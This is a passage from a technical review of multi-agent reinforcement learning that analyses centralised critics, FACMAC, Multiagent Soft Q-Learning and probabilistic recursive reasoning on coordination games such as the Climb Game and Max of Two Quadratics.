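A decentralised critic averages over the partners' actions while it learns values, whereas with a centralised critic the actor does the averaging. When agent 2 tries u1 against a random partner in the Climb Game, a decentralised critic gives −6.3 every time. A centralised critic gives 11, −30 or 0, depending on the partner's action, and these also average −6.3.

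The theorem assumes that both critics are exact for the current policies, which Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic, and that the samples come from those policies. It also assumes that both critics use histories, whereas many implementations give the centralised critic the true state. In the journal version, they prove that a critic based on the state alone can bias the gradient when agents observe only part of the state. Roughly, a critic given the state undervalues actions that would help an agent find out about the state.

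The theorem covers COMA with a history-based critic, since COMA's baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It doesn't strictly cover MADDPG, because MADDPG's actor follows the critic's gradient at stored partner actions. But the theorem removes the main theoretical reason to expect a centralised critic, by itself, to lead a team out of a local optimum. The Climb Game has one state and no hidden information, so the questions about histories and states don't arise there.

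### The price in variance

A second theorem shows that, with converged critics, the variance of the gradient is at least as large with a centralised critic as with a decentralised one. The journal version gives the difference as the average of the squared gradient term times the variance of Q(h, a) over the partners' histories and actions, given the agent's own. Neither factor can be negative, so the difference can't be either.

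Part of this variance comes from the partners' random actions and part from their observations. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the second part with a guessing game in which two agents each observe a random bit and then choose a bit. The team earns 10 if both agents choose the bit the other observed, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. Every choice is worth 0 on average, and a decentralised critic always gives this value. A centralised critic correctly gives 10, −10 or 0, with a variance of 50, but none of that variation helps an agent choose.

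COMA's baseline is meant to reduce such noise, and how much it helps depends on the game. If the team's reward is the sum of each agent's separate contribution, subtracting the baseline cancels the other agents' contributions exactly. In the Climb Game, the reward depends on the combination of the two actions, so much less cancels. With both agents acting at random, the average square of the number that multiplies agent 2's gradient is 226 with raw centralised values, 188 with COMA's baseline, and 25 with a decentralised critic, even without a baseline.

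### The Climb Game and Move Box

Lyu and colleagues ran the Climb Game 50 times with each kind of critic. With both kinds, the agents settled near (u3, u3), for a reward of about 5. This agrees with the theorem, because the agents did no better with the centralised critic even though it could represent the value of (u1, u1).

However, (u3, u3), the end point they describe as a shadowed equilibrium, is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 gains a point by switching to u2. According to the journal version, the history-based gradient also leads to a local optimum that is guaranteed to be an equilibrium, so an exact learner should not settle at (u3, u3).

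There are at least two plausible explanations. One is that learning had become very slow. With the usual softmax policies, the push towards an action is proportional to the probability of that action. If agent 2 plays u2 in one round in a thousand, a gain of one point produces a push of about 0.001, and the learning curve looks flat long before learning has finished. The other explanation is that agent 1 was still acting partly at random. Switching to u2 raises agent 2's expected reward only if agent 1 almost never plays u1, because that combination loses 30 points. If agent 1 still plays u1 and u2 more than 4 per cent of the time each, u3 remains agent 2's best action.

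In either case, the agents stalled at 5 but were not trapped there. More training with less exploration should take them to (u2, u2) and a reward of 7, as it did for Claus and Boutilier's learners. If another algorithm raises the reward on this game from 5 to 7, the gain could therefore come from longer training or better settings, and does not show that an agent anticipates its partner's response. A method has to reach 11 to show that it has overcome the problem.

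In Move Box, a multi-step game, two agents on a grid can move a heavy box only by pushing it together. Delivering it to the near destination earns 10, and delivering it to the far one earns 100. Again, teams with either kind of critic delivered the box to the near destination. Lyu and colleagues also call this a shadowed equilibrium.

The difficulty is somewhat different from the one in the Climb Game. If the agents chose a destination once and earned nothing when they disagreed, a partner equally likely to choose either would make the far one worth 50 and the near one worth 5, so the far one would be the obvious choice. The trouble more likely comes from the length of the route, since two exploring agents have to push the same way for longer before they see the 100. A response model would not remove that problem, because the team still has to find the reward first.

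### When a centralised critic does help

The theorems assume converged critics, and the practical case for centralised critics is that they may be easier to train. Suppose agent 1 in the Climb Game changes from random play to always playing u3. The correct value of u2 for agent 2 jumps from −5.7 to 6. A decentralised critic has to relearn this value from new experience, and until it does, it trains the actor on an outdated estimate. A centralised critic has a separate entry for each joint action, and none of the nine entries changes when agent 1's policy does.

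In longer games the advantage is only partial, because the value of a joint action includes later rewards. Those rewards depend on what the partners will do from the next step on, so both kinds of critic become outdated as policies change. Lyu and colleagues expect centralised critics to be less biased during training but to cause noisier policy updates, with the better choice depending on the task. A centralised critic's input also grows with the number of agents, but in StarCraft, Foerster and colleagues found that the difficulty of exploring with many agents limited COMA more than the size of its critic did.

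Lyu and colleagues found little difference between the two critics across a wide range of other tasks, including the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a later collection of StarCraft battles. Foerster and colleagues had reported a large gap. The two studies used different scenarios and implementations, but Lyu and colleagues also gave both critics the same type of information and used no counterfactual baseline, so some of COMA's original lead probably came from the state information and the baseline.

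Where they did find a difference, decentralised critics often did better. One example is Dec-Tiger, in which two agents can listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening a door. Opening the correct door together gives a reward of 20, and opening different doors gives −100. Agents trained with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened a prearranged door. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, which kept the policies too unstable to coordinate after listening. In a pursuit task, the centralised critic also fell behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 cells and the partners' observations became more varied.

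Newer evidence from teams of language models is more favourable to centralised critics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, trained teams whose members write in parallel and share a reward for the combined result, with each complete response counting as one action. They compared a centralised critic, one decentralised critic per agent, and MAGRPO, a critic-free method from an earlier paper by Liu, Liang and colleagues, *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

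On writing tasks, which were short and gave frequent rewards, all three methods performed about equally well. On coding tasks with sparse rewards and on longer tasks in the game Minecraft, the centralised critic did best. The decentralised critics failed to converge, and MAGRPO needed many more samples. If a method without a critic samples several joint responses at every turn and continues from each one, the number of model calls grows quickly with the number of turns. By the paper's formula, two agents that sample four responses per turn over four turns need 680 model calls per episode.

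This result is compatible with the equal-gradient theorem, which does not cover critics that never converge. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation as the earlier papers, that each decentralised critic learns only from its own agent's history while the other agents' policies keep changing. So the advantage they found is in learning stable values over long tasks. They did not test whether the centralised critic helps a team leave a poor equilibrium for a better one.

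Their critic is in fact further from a response model than COMA's is. It estimates V(h), the value of the joint history before anyone responds, and takes no current actions as input. Every agent's update then uses the same number,

δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h),

which measures how much better the turn went than expected. This is essentially the simple design that Foerster and colleagues rejected in favour of the counterfactual baseline, because it does not separate one agent's contribution from another's. It suits language models for a practical reason. COMA's baseline sums over all of an agent's possible actions, and nobody can list all possible written responses.

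A plain centralised critic is also not always enough to make a team worthwhile. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, compared two-agent teams trained with such a critic against a single agent trained with an actor-critic method. They also tested a version that learns to predict the partner's action. The scores are success rates, or answer-matching scores for the two gathering tasks on the web, all in per cent:

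| Task | single agent | team, plain centralised critic | team, with partner-action prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource Gathering (Minecraft) | 70.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 |
| Bridge Building (Minecraft) | 30.1 | 80.6 | 89.3 |
| Cross-Lingual Gathering (web) | 51.9 | 45.1 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Source Gathering (web) | 19.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| Stateful Tool (phone assistant) | 55.8 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| Filesystem Wrangling | 66.9 | 58.9 | 64.6 |

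The plain team lost to the single agent on two tasks. In one of them, Filesystem Wrangling, one agent can only read files and the other can only change them, so the second has to wait for the first. A single agent avoids this handover. Teams whose agents predicted their partners' actions did better than plain teams on all six tasks, but slightly worse than the single agent on those two. A full version that also predicts hidden facts about the task beat the single agent on all six.

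Chen and colleagues' model forecasts the partner's action from information available before the agent has chosen its own response. The forecast therefore can't vary with that response, so the last column doesn't support predicting responses. The forecast also isn't used directly in the value of an action. During training, the program compares the forecast with what the partner did and uses the error to improve an internal summary of the situation, which both the actor and the critic receive. The plain team lacks this summary, so some of the gain may come from the summary rather than the forecast. The gains are also modest (2 to 9 points), and on five of the six tasks they are smaller than the standard deviation of the plain team's scores.

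## Improving all agents' actions together

A centralised critic for the Climb Game holds the values of all nine joint actions, so the best one is easy to find. COMA and MADDPG don't use the critic to search for it, because each actor adjusts only its own action. An algorithm can instead use the critic to search over complete joint actions, without a separate model of how a partner would respond. Multiagent Soft Q-Learning samples from the whole range of joint actions, while FACMAC (factored multi-agent centralised policy gradients) starts from the team's current actions and follows the critic's gradient.

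### Multiagent Soft Q-Learning: every agent plans for the whole team

If the list of actions is short, a team with a good critic can pick the joint action with the highest Q and have each agent play its part. Wei and colleagues wanted the same for continuous actions, where no list exists and following the gradient only leads to a nearby peak. They adapted Soft Q-Learning, a single-agent method by Haarnoja and colleagues that gives a policy extra credit for staying random. It replaces the highest Q in a situation with the soft value

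V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where the sum runs over all joint actions (an integral, if they are continuous) and α is the temperature. The critic's target is r + γV(s′), and the matching policy picks joint action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). As α approaches zero, V approaches the highest Q and the policy settles on the best joint action.

The Climb Game shows what the temperature does. With an exact critic, the formulas give:

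| Temperature α | soft value V | probability of (u1, u1) in the joint policy | chance that both agents actually play u1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 24.5 | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 60% | 38% |
| 1 | 11.03 | 97% | 95% |

The last two columns differ because the agents sample their actions separately. Each agent's own policy takes that agent's observation and outputs a complete joint action, but the agent performs only its own part. At a high temperature, the two agents often sample different joint actions and so perform parts of different plans. This happens less often as the temperature falls, provided that one joint action is clearly best.

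This joint policy implicitly contains a response model. Given agent 1's action, the policy's probabilities for agent 2's actions are exactly the softmax response, proportional to exp(Q/α). An agent therefore pairs its own u1 mostly with its partner's u1, whatever the partner is currently doing.

Sampling from such a policy is hard when actions are continuous. Soft Q-Learning trains a network to turn random noise into actions that roughly follow the formula. This network can cover several peaks at once, whereas a typical actor produces a single bell curve around one action. Training starts at a high temperature, so the agents try joint actions across the whole range. The program then quickly lowers, or anneals, the temperature so that each policy concentrates on one peak.

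### The 72 per cent result and the cost of more agents

Wei and colleagues compared their method, Multiagent Soft Q-Learning, with MADDPG on Max of Two Quadratics. Both trained for 150 epochs of 100 steps, with learning starting once the buffer held 1,000 samples. The temperature stayed at 1 until epoch 100 and then fell to 0.001 over 15 epochs. In 50 runs, Multiagent Soft Q-Learning converged to the high peak 72 per cent of the time, and MADDPG never did.

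Both methods multiplied the rewards by 0.1, so the starting temperature of α = 1 corresponds to 10 on the original reward scale. At that temperature, an exact soft policy would put roughly 30 per cent of its probability on the high hill. By α = 0.1, the share would be above 99.9 per cent. An exact learner would therefore reach the high peak every time, so the 14 failed runs probably reflect errors in the critic or in the sampling network. If the sampling network stops producing actions near (5, 5) before the temperature falls, it has little chance of finding them again. Wei and colleagues suggest trying other annealing schedules.

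The comparison does not separate the effect of the joint policy from the effect of the wide exploration that comes with it. Both probably matter, since even a single controller needs exploration to get past the low peak in this game, and exploration alone does not remove the averaging over the partner's actions.

Wide sampling works well here because the game is small. A random joint action has about an 8 per cent chance of earning a positive reward, which only the high hill offers. If each added agent contributed one more squared term to each hill, the chance would fall to about 0.05 per cent with five agents and about one in 40 million with ten. Multiagent Soft Q-Learning also requires every agent's policy to generate actions for the whole team, so ten agents need ten policies that each search a ten-dimensional space. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the joint action can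 grow very quickly.

They also tested only games with a single state. In a longer game with partial information, each agent would have to work out the team's plan from its own observations, and two agents that saw different things could arrive at different plans. Ma and colleagues point out that the method also needs a shared reward.

### FACMAC: a critic built from parts

Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, kept one ordinary policy per agent and changed both the critic and the actor's update in MADDPG. MADDPG's critic takes all observations and actions as one long input, which becomes hard to learn from as the team grows. FACMAC trains a single critic for the team and assembles it from smaller ones:

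Q(s, h, a) = g(s, Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)).

Each Qᵢ receives only agent i's history and action. The function g is a small mixing network whose weights depend on the state. In the standard version these weights can't be negative, so raising any Qᵢ never lowers the total.

This restriction comes from QMIX, an earlier method that has no actors. In QMIX, each agent takes the action with its own highest Qᵢ, and the restriction ensures that these choices together form the joint action with the highest total value. The restriction also limits what the critic can represent. In the Climb Game, u1 is better than u2 for agent 2 if agent 1 plays u1, but worse if agent 1 plays u2. A monotonic critic has to rank agent 2's actions the same way in both cases, so it can't represent the dependence on agent 1's action that makes coordination worthwhile.

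FACMAC doesn't need a monotonic critic, because its actors choose the actions. Peng and colleagues therefore also tested a nonmonotonic version, in which the weights can have either sign. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) still uses a monotonic critic, trained on stored episodes. To compute the critic's target, it samples one next joint action from the current policies, because the number of steps needed to average over all joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

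The actor's update, which Peng and colleagues call the centralised policy gradient, works as follows:

1. The program draws stored situations from the replay buffer and leaves the stored actions aside.
2. Every agent computes the action its current policy would take in each situation.
3. The critic evaluates this joint action, and the program computes the slope of Q with respect to all of the actions.
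4. All the actors move along that slope together.

MADDPG does the same for one agent at a time, taking the partners' actions from the replay buffer. Peng and colleagues see two problems with this. First, each agent improves its own action assuming the others stay fixed, so the team can get stuck where no agent can improve the result by changing only its own action. Second, the stored actions may be very different from what the partners would do now, and Peng and colleagues regard this mismatch as the source of relative overgeneralisation.

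### The narrow path

A game with two agents illustrates the difference between changing one agent's action and changing both together. Each agent chooses a number, and the reward rises gradually along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Everywhere else there is a small penalty that grows with the distance from (0, 0). If only one agent moves away from 0, the pair leaves the path and loses reward, so both must move together along the path to gain.

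MADDPG quickly got stuck in a local optimum and was still there after 200,000 steps, whereas MADDPG with the centralised policy gradient reliably reached the best outcome. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with a diagram of the starting point, where each agent's own gradient is zero but the centralised gradient points up the path.

The standard version of FACMAC, which uses the centralised gradient with a monotonic critic, also failed on this game, but the nonmonotonic version succeeded. So the centralised gradient is not enough unless the critic can represent the path. Peng and colleagues conclude that nonmonotonic factored critics can solve tasks that a single undivided critic cannot, but the modified MADDPG solved this game with an undivided critic.

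### Why the diagram cannot be right

For a differentiable critic and actors with separate parameters, the chain rule gives the centralised gradient for two agents as

( ∇μ₁ · ∂Q/∂a₁ , ∇μ₂ · ∂Q/∂a₂ ),

with both slopes taken at the current actions. The first entry is agent 1's own gradient and the second is agent 2's. Computing them together adds no third term for moving jointly. To first order, the gain from a joint move is just the sum of the gains from its separate parts. If every agent's gradient is zero at a point, the centralised gradient is zero there too.

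The actors follow the learned critic, and agents that compute their gradients separately can use whatever slope the critic has at (0, 0) equally well. The explanation therefore still fails even if the true reward has a kink at that point and so has no gradient there.

An older theorem establishes the same result for policies that choose actions at random. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that a central program adjusting all the agents' policies makes the same updates at every step as agents that each adjust their own, provided that the agents act independently and learn simultaneously. This is because the logarithm of a joint action's probability is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent, and each agent's parameters appear only in its own term.

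They also showed that every strict equilibrium, where an agent that switches alone always gets a lower reward, is a local optimum for this kind of learning. In the Climb Game, (u2, u2) is a strict equilibrium, so gradient learning that has settled there will not leave, however the program organises the calculation.

The code of an independent implementation matches this reading. *Factored Multi-Agent Centralised Policy Gradients*, a documentation page from the multi-agent algorithm library CleanMARL, gives FACMAC's update as one gradient per agent. According to the page, the actor update differs from MADDPG's by taking the partners' actions from their current policies instead of the buffer.

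### Where the gain could come from

Current actions can make a large difference even though the gradient contains no joint term. Take a smooth game that resembles the narrow path near its start, with the reward

r = 3a₁a₂ − a₁² − a₂².

At (0, 0), an agent that moves alone to a loses a², so the point is an equilibrium. If both agents move to t, they gain t². The point is therefore a saddle. All gradients are zero there, but learning rarely stays exactly on a point.

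Suppose small errors have moved both policies to 0.1. Agent 1's slope is 3a₂ − 2a₁. With the partner's current action, the slope is +0.1, so agent 1 moves further up. Agent 2 does the same, and both move away from the saddle at 0, each following only its own gradient. With stored partner actions that average 0, the slope is −0.2, so the agents keep returning to the saddle.

The buffer eventually catches up with the current actions. In this example, the slope turns positive once the stored actions average more than two thirds of the current ones, but that can take a long time. Peng and colleagues kept the latest million steps in their robot tasks, and a buffer of that size would still contain every action from a run of 200,000 steps.

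This explanation also fits the failure of the monotonic critic. Without a term like 3a₁a₂, the critic can't represent that moving up is good for one agent only if the other has moved up too. The explanation also fits the paper's remark that the centralised and separate gradients are equivalent for critics that add up the Qᵢ. With such a critic, the slope for one agent doesn't depend on the others' actions, so it makes no difference whether those actions are stored or current.

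Shared parameters may have helped. All agents in FACMAC normally use one actor network, although Peng and colleagues say the method doesn't require this. If both agents in the path game received the same input, a shared network would give them the same action, so the team could only move along the diagonal, where the path lies. Training the network would then add the two agents' slopes, giving the slope along the path. This can't be the whole explanation. The paper's appendix also describes shared actors in MADDPG for the larger benchmarks, and if MADDPG used them in the path game too, both versions had the same advantage. Sharing could still have made current actions more effective than with separate actors.

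Another possibility is that the learned critic smooths the reward. A neural network trained on scattered samples may turn a narrow path into a broad slope that rises slightly for each agent even at (0, 0). Each agent could then improve its action alone, which would partly remove the trap. Both versions of MADDPG train the same kind of critic but compute its gradient at different joint actions, so smoothing could help one more than the other. Running the path game with separate actors and an exact critic would show how much sharing and smoothing contribute. On the present evidence, the change from stored to current actions is the most likely cause, because it is the only difference between the two update rules.

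### Larger tasks

The same reading applies to Peng and colleagues' ablations, in which they switched the centralised gradient on and off while keeping the critic the same. The tasks were two StarCraft battles and a simulated swimming robot whose body segments belong to different agents:

| Task | effect of the centralised gradient in MADDPG | effect in FACMAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft, 2 units against 64 enemies | clearly better | less variation between runs |
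| StarCraft, MMM2 (rated "super hard") | none, both versions learned nothing useful | clearly better |
| Swimmer, 2 agents | none | none |
| Swimmer, 10 agents | no clear gain reported | clearly better |

The gains vary in size. Peng and colleagues conclude that a factored critic makes better use of the centralised gradient when there are many agents or actions. A plausible reason is that a stored joint action is more likely to differ from the current one in an important way when the team is large.

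The factored critic seems to have contributed at least as much as the centralised gradient. Even without that gradient, FACMAC did much better than MADDPG on both StarCraft maps. Another method, COMIX, has the same kind of factored critic but no actors. It finds each agent's action by sampling 64 candidates, fitting a bell curve to the best six and sampling again. FACMAC performed about as well as COMIX on the continuous tasks, and Peng and colleagues infer that the factoring mattered more there than the rest of the algorithm.

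One experiment by Peng and colleagues tests coordination more directly. In a pursuit game with three predators, the team earned 10 if one caught the prey while another was close by, and lost 1 if a predator caught it alone. MADDPG and standard FACMAC learned nothing useful, while nonmonotonic FACMAC learned to capture the prey. This is good evidence that the critic must be able to represent how one agent's best action depends on another's. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the centralised gradient, because they report no run of MADDPG with that gradient on this task. Nonmonotonic FACMAC also did significantly worse than the standard version on the harder StarCraft maps.

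### A saddle and a separate peak

Peng and colleagues say that using current actions cures relative overgeneralisation, whereas Ma and colleagues say it may cause the problem. The claims concern different traps. On the narrow path, a better joint action lies next to the current one, and agents that keep up with each other can follow the path to its end. In Max of Two Quadratics, the better peak lies across a valley, so from the usual start the gradient at the current actions leads to the lower peak even if both agents move together.

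Ma and colleagues' experiments bear this out. A multi-agent soft actor-critic that sampled the partners' current actions still ended up at the low peak.

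## Learning a model of the response: probabilistic recursive reasoning

To cross that valley, each agent needs weights that depend on its own action, so that when it considers moving towards the high peak, it can expect its partner to move there too. Wen and colleagues proposed learning these weights with probabilistic recursive reasoning (PR2), in which each agent trains a response model alongside its actor and critic. "Recursive" refers to chains such as "I believe that you believe that I believe". PR2 uses only the first level, in which an agent considers how the others would react to its action. Wen and colleagues stopped there partly because psychologists have found that people reason one or two levels deep on average.

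### A different way to split the joint policy

COMA and MADDPG treat the joint policy as a product of separate policies, πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s). PR2 writes it as

π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | s) = πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ),

where the second factor is the others' policy given agent i's action. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any joint policy. The others can split the same policy the opposite way, with their own action first and agent i's reply second.

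Agent i's expected return is then the average over states of

Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · [ Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) · Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ],

with the outer sum over its own actions and the inner sum over the others'. The update treats only the first factor as depending on agent i's parameters. Since ∇πᵢ equals πᵢ · ∇ log πᵢ, the gradient is the average of

∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) · Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The agent doesn't know the conditional policy π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ), so PR2 replaces it with a learned model, ρ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ). Wen and colleagues show that samples from ρ still give the exact gradient if each one is weighted by π₋ᵢ/ρ. But when the agents choose simultaneously and independently, the true conditional policy is the partners' ordinary policy. The weighted samples would therefore give the ordinary average, because Σ ρ · (π₋ᵢ/ρ) · Q = Σ π₋ᵢ · Q. The algorithm omits the weights, and this is the only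 reason that PR2's update differs from the usual one, although the omission looks like a practical approximation in the derivation.

### Inferring the response from the agent's own critic

In PR2, Wen and colleagues derive ρ from a principle known as control as inference, rather than training it to match the partners' observed behaviour. They define an ideal distribution over whole episodes, in which an episode's probability grows exponentially with agent i's total reward. They then look for the πᵢ and ρ whose distribution over episodes is closest to that ideal, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The environment's probabilities cancel, which leaves the goal of maximising agent i's reward plus the entropy of πᵢ and ρ.

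For a given action aᵢ, the best ρ maximises

Σ ρ(a₋ᵢ) · [ Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − log ρ(a₋ᵢ) ],

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative to zero makes Q − log ρ the same for all the partners' actions, so

ρ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) ∝ exp(Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

This is the softmax response with a temperature of 1. If the critic has learned the Climb Game exactly, agent 2's three actions have values of about 11, 6.7 and 4.9 under this response, almost the same as under the best response.

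The formula uses agent i's own Q and leaves out the partners' rewards and past behaviour, so the model predicts whichever reply would suit agent i best. Wen, Yang and Wang (2019), three of the researchers behind PR2, write in their follow-up, *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, that in cooperative games the formula means the agent believes its opponent will act in the agent's interest. They defend this as a reasonable assumption about partners who share the objective, but the prediction can be badly wrong if the rewards differ.

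For small games, Wen and colleagues also offer a version that counts how often each partner action accompanied each of the agent's own, which in a static game reduces to Banerjee and Sen's method. The choice between the two matters in their first experiment, a game with conflicting interests. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | player 2: first action | player 2: second action |
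| --- | --- | --- |
| **player 1: first action** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **player 1: second action** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time. Ordinary gradient learners circle around this point, while PR2-Q, the version of PR2 for small games, converged to it.

The derived formula would not normally produce this result. With exact values and a temperature of 1, player 1 would expect its first action to meet player 2's second action 95 per cent of the time, because that reply gives player 1 the highest reward. It would value its own two actions at 2.9 and 1.7. Under the algorithm's selection rule, it would then choose the first about 76 per cent of the time, whatever player 2 did. Estimates made by counting player 2's responses approach their real frequencies, and learning can then settle at one half. A very high temperature would have the same effect,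 but counting seems the more likely explanation.

### The training loop

With continuous actions, the agent can't sum over every possible reply, so PR2 uses the sampling network from Soft Q-Learning. The network takes the state, the agent's own action and random noise, and outputs a reply. Training moves a group of sampled replies toward higher critic values, while a second term pushes them apart. Unlike the network in Multiagent Soft Q-Learning, it generates only the other agents' part of the joint action.

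The actor-critic version, PR2-AC, uses deterministic actors. For agent i, the training loop is:

1. All agents act, with some noise for exploration. Agent i stores the state, the joint action, its own reward and the next state s′ in its replay buffer.
2. For each sampled experience, a slowly changing copy of its policy picks its next action aᵢ′, and the response model supplies several replies to it. The critic's target is rᵢ plus γ times the average of Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ′) over these replies, computed with a slow copy of the critic.
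3. The critic moves Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) towards the target, with all the actions as stored.
4. The actor moves along the critic's slope with respect to agent i's own action, averaged over sampled replies.
5. The response network takes a step towards the softmax of the critic, and the slow copies follow.

In step 4, the actor holds the replies fixed, although they would change if aᵢ changed. It still follows the correct gradient of the log-sum value if ρ is accurate, because the derivative of log Σ exp(Q) with respect to aᵢ is exactly Σ ρ · ∂Q/∂aᵢ.

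The critic's target in step 2 also uses the replies, so PR2 assumes favourable responses at later steps too, much as Littman's friend rule does.

In PR2, each agent has a centralised critic in the usual sense, because the critic takes the joint action and the full state during training and the actor runs without it afterwards. Wen and colleagues describe training as decentralised and say that PR2 has no central critic, since no agent needs the others' policy parameters, which standard MADDPG uses for its target. PR2 is the forerunner of the method by Ma and colleagues, which makes the response model explicitly central.

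### Reaching the high peak

In Max of Two Quadratics, Wen and colleagues compared PR2-AC with MADDPG, Multiagent Soft Q-Learning and three versions of DDPG. The first was plain DDPG, and the second, DDPG-OM, learned to predict the partner's recent behaviour and passed the prediction to the critic. The third adjusted the gradients with a technique meant to help learners settle at a local equilibrium. Training lasted 350 iterations of 25 steps.

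PR2-AC reached the high peak at (5, 5). The other methods went to the low peak, although Multiagent Soft Q-Learning had what Wen and colleagues call a "small chance" of finding the high one. DDPG-OM is the most informative comparison because it also predicts the partner's action, but its prediction does not depend on the agent's own action. Its failure suggests that adding a partner model alone is not enough. The comparison is imperfect because DDPG-OM learns from what the partner did, while PR2 learns from which partner actions would yield high reward.

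The "small chance" contrasts with the 72 per cent success rate that Wei and colleagues had reported for Multiagent Soft Q-Learning a year earlier. The training schedules probably explain much of the gap. Wei and colleagues explored at a high temperature for 10,000 steps before lowering it, whereas Wen and colleagues trained for 8,750 steps in total, with the annealing parameter set to 0.5. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that Multiagent Soft Q-Learning is extremely sensitive to when and how the temperature falls, and present it as an advantage of PR2 that it needs no such tuning. Their result suggests that Multiagent Soft Q-Learning is fragile, but it does not show that a well-tuned version rarely works. They report no success rate for PR2 to compare with the 72 per cent.

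The response model also cannot explain PR2's success by itself. With an exact critic, the slope at 0 points towards the low peak whatever the partner does, so no weighting of the partner's actions can reverse the actor's direction there. Exploration noise only changes which experience the critic learns from. The actor's update still uses the slope at the policy's own action, so the noise doesn't directly move the actor across the valley.

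The critic's errors must therefore have helped the actors. A neural network that has seen a few high rewards near (5, 5) may spread them over neighbouring actions and create an upward slope where the true reward has none. This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that if PR2 finds the peak among the joint actions, the agents quickly take a short cut out of the low basin. The response model lets each agent separately make use of the peak once it has been found, but doesn't itself find it.

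### Partners and adversaries that learn differently

The shortcut also depends on both agents using PR2, as a PR2 agent never led a different kind of learner to (5, 5) in Wen and colleagues' experiments. When they paired it with a DDPG-OM or MADDPG agent, the pair went to the low peak. With a plain DDPG or Multiagent Soft Q-Learning agent, the pair settled at neither peak. Wen and colleagues attribute these two failures to settle to the defects of independent learning, but that explanation doesn't fit Multiagent Soft Q-Learning, which trains a critic on joint actions.

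These pairings are a harder test of the forecast than self-play. Two PR2 agents can both be wrong about how a partner would respond and still meet at the high peak, because each heads there independently. A partner that doesn't assume cooperation learns from the rewards it actually receives, which near the start lead it towards −5.

Wen and colleagues also tested PR2-AC in the particle world, a set of simple two-dimensional environments from the MADDPG paper. In cooperative navigation, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and PR2-AC had the best score of all the methods. This suggests that the approach works with several agents and many states. But the task was not designed around a poor equilibrium, so the higher score does not show that PR2 escaped from one.

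In the other three tasks, PR2 agents played against adversaries trained with other methods. In keep-away, an adversary tries to push an agent away from a landmark. In predator-prey, three slow predators chase a faster prey. In physical deception, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and have to hide this from an adversary. PR2 did better than DDPG, DDPG-OM and Multiagent Soft Q-Learning in these tasks but worse than MADDPG, and its result in physical deception was especially poor.

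Wen and colleagues attribute PR2's worse result against MADDPG to unequal information. MADDPG's critic had access to the PR2 agents' exact policies during training, so the adversary could learn to detect the deception, while PR2 had no such access to the adversary's policy. That may well be part of the explanation, but PR2's response formula also assumes that the adversary will act as the deceivers want, which is a poor basis for planning a deception. The same faulty assumption applied against the weaker adversaries, but it may have done less harm there.

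### One equilibrium in the theorem, two in the game

Wen and colleagues prove that PR2's value updates converge in symmetric games with only one equilibrium, provided that it is either the global optimum or a saddle point. The core of the proof is that if two versions of Q differ by at most ε everywhere, their log-sum values also differ by at most ε. The next update multiplies this difference by γ, which is below one, so repeated updates bring the two versions together. The uniqueness condition leaves only one equilibrium payoff for the values to approach.

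Max of Two Quadratics, the game that best displays PR2's advantage, has two pure equilibria. The theorem assumes only one, so it does not cover this game or the Climb Game. The main difficulty in these games is choosing between equilibria, which the theorem does not address. Getting the values to converge is easier, because with a single state the future adds the same amount to the value of every joint action, and the critic mostly has to learn the rewards.

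The proof also does not extend to neural networks. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) note in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that PR2 has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium when agents use them and learn simultaneously. They combined PR2 with two standard independent learners, Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation, and tested the combinations on eight games in which each agent had its own goal, such as reaching a target without colliding.

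For each game, Adalat and colleagues selected the combination of learning method and agent that achieved its goal most often. A PR2 variant came first in three pursuit games, with success rates of 97.5 to 100 per cent, and training any one agent further produced almost no gain from changing its strategy. Methods without PR2 came first in the other five games, including a repeated Stag Hunt, where players must coordinate on the better of two equilibria. PR2 therefore remains competitive, but because only the most successful agent was selected, little can be inferred about how the rest of the group fared.

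### ROMMEO: optimism limited by experience

PR2's formula can predict a reply that the partner has never given. *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2019) keeps this optimism but ties it to the partner's past actions. Its method, ROMMEO, also reverses the order of PR2's factorisation. The agent first forecasts the partner's action with a model ρ(a₋ᵢ | s), then chooses its own action in response with a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s, a₋ᵢ). Because the forecast does not depend on the agent's own action, ρ is not strictly a response model.

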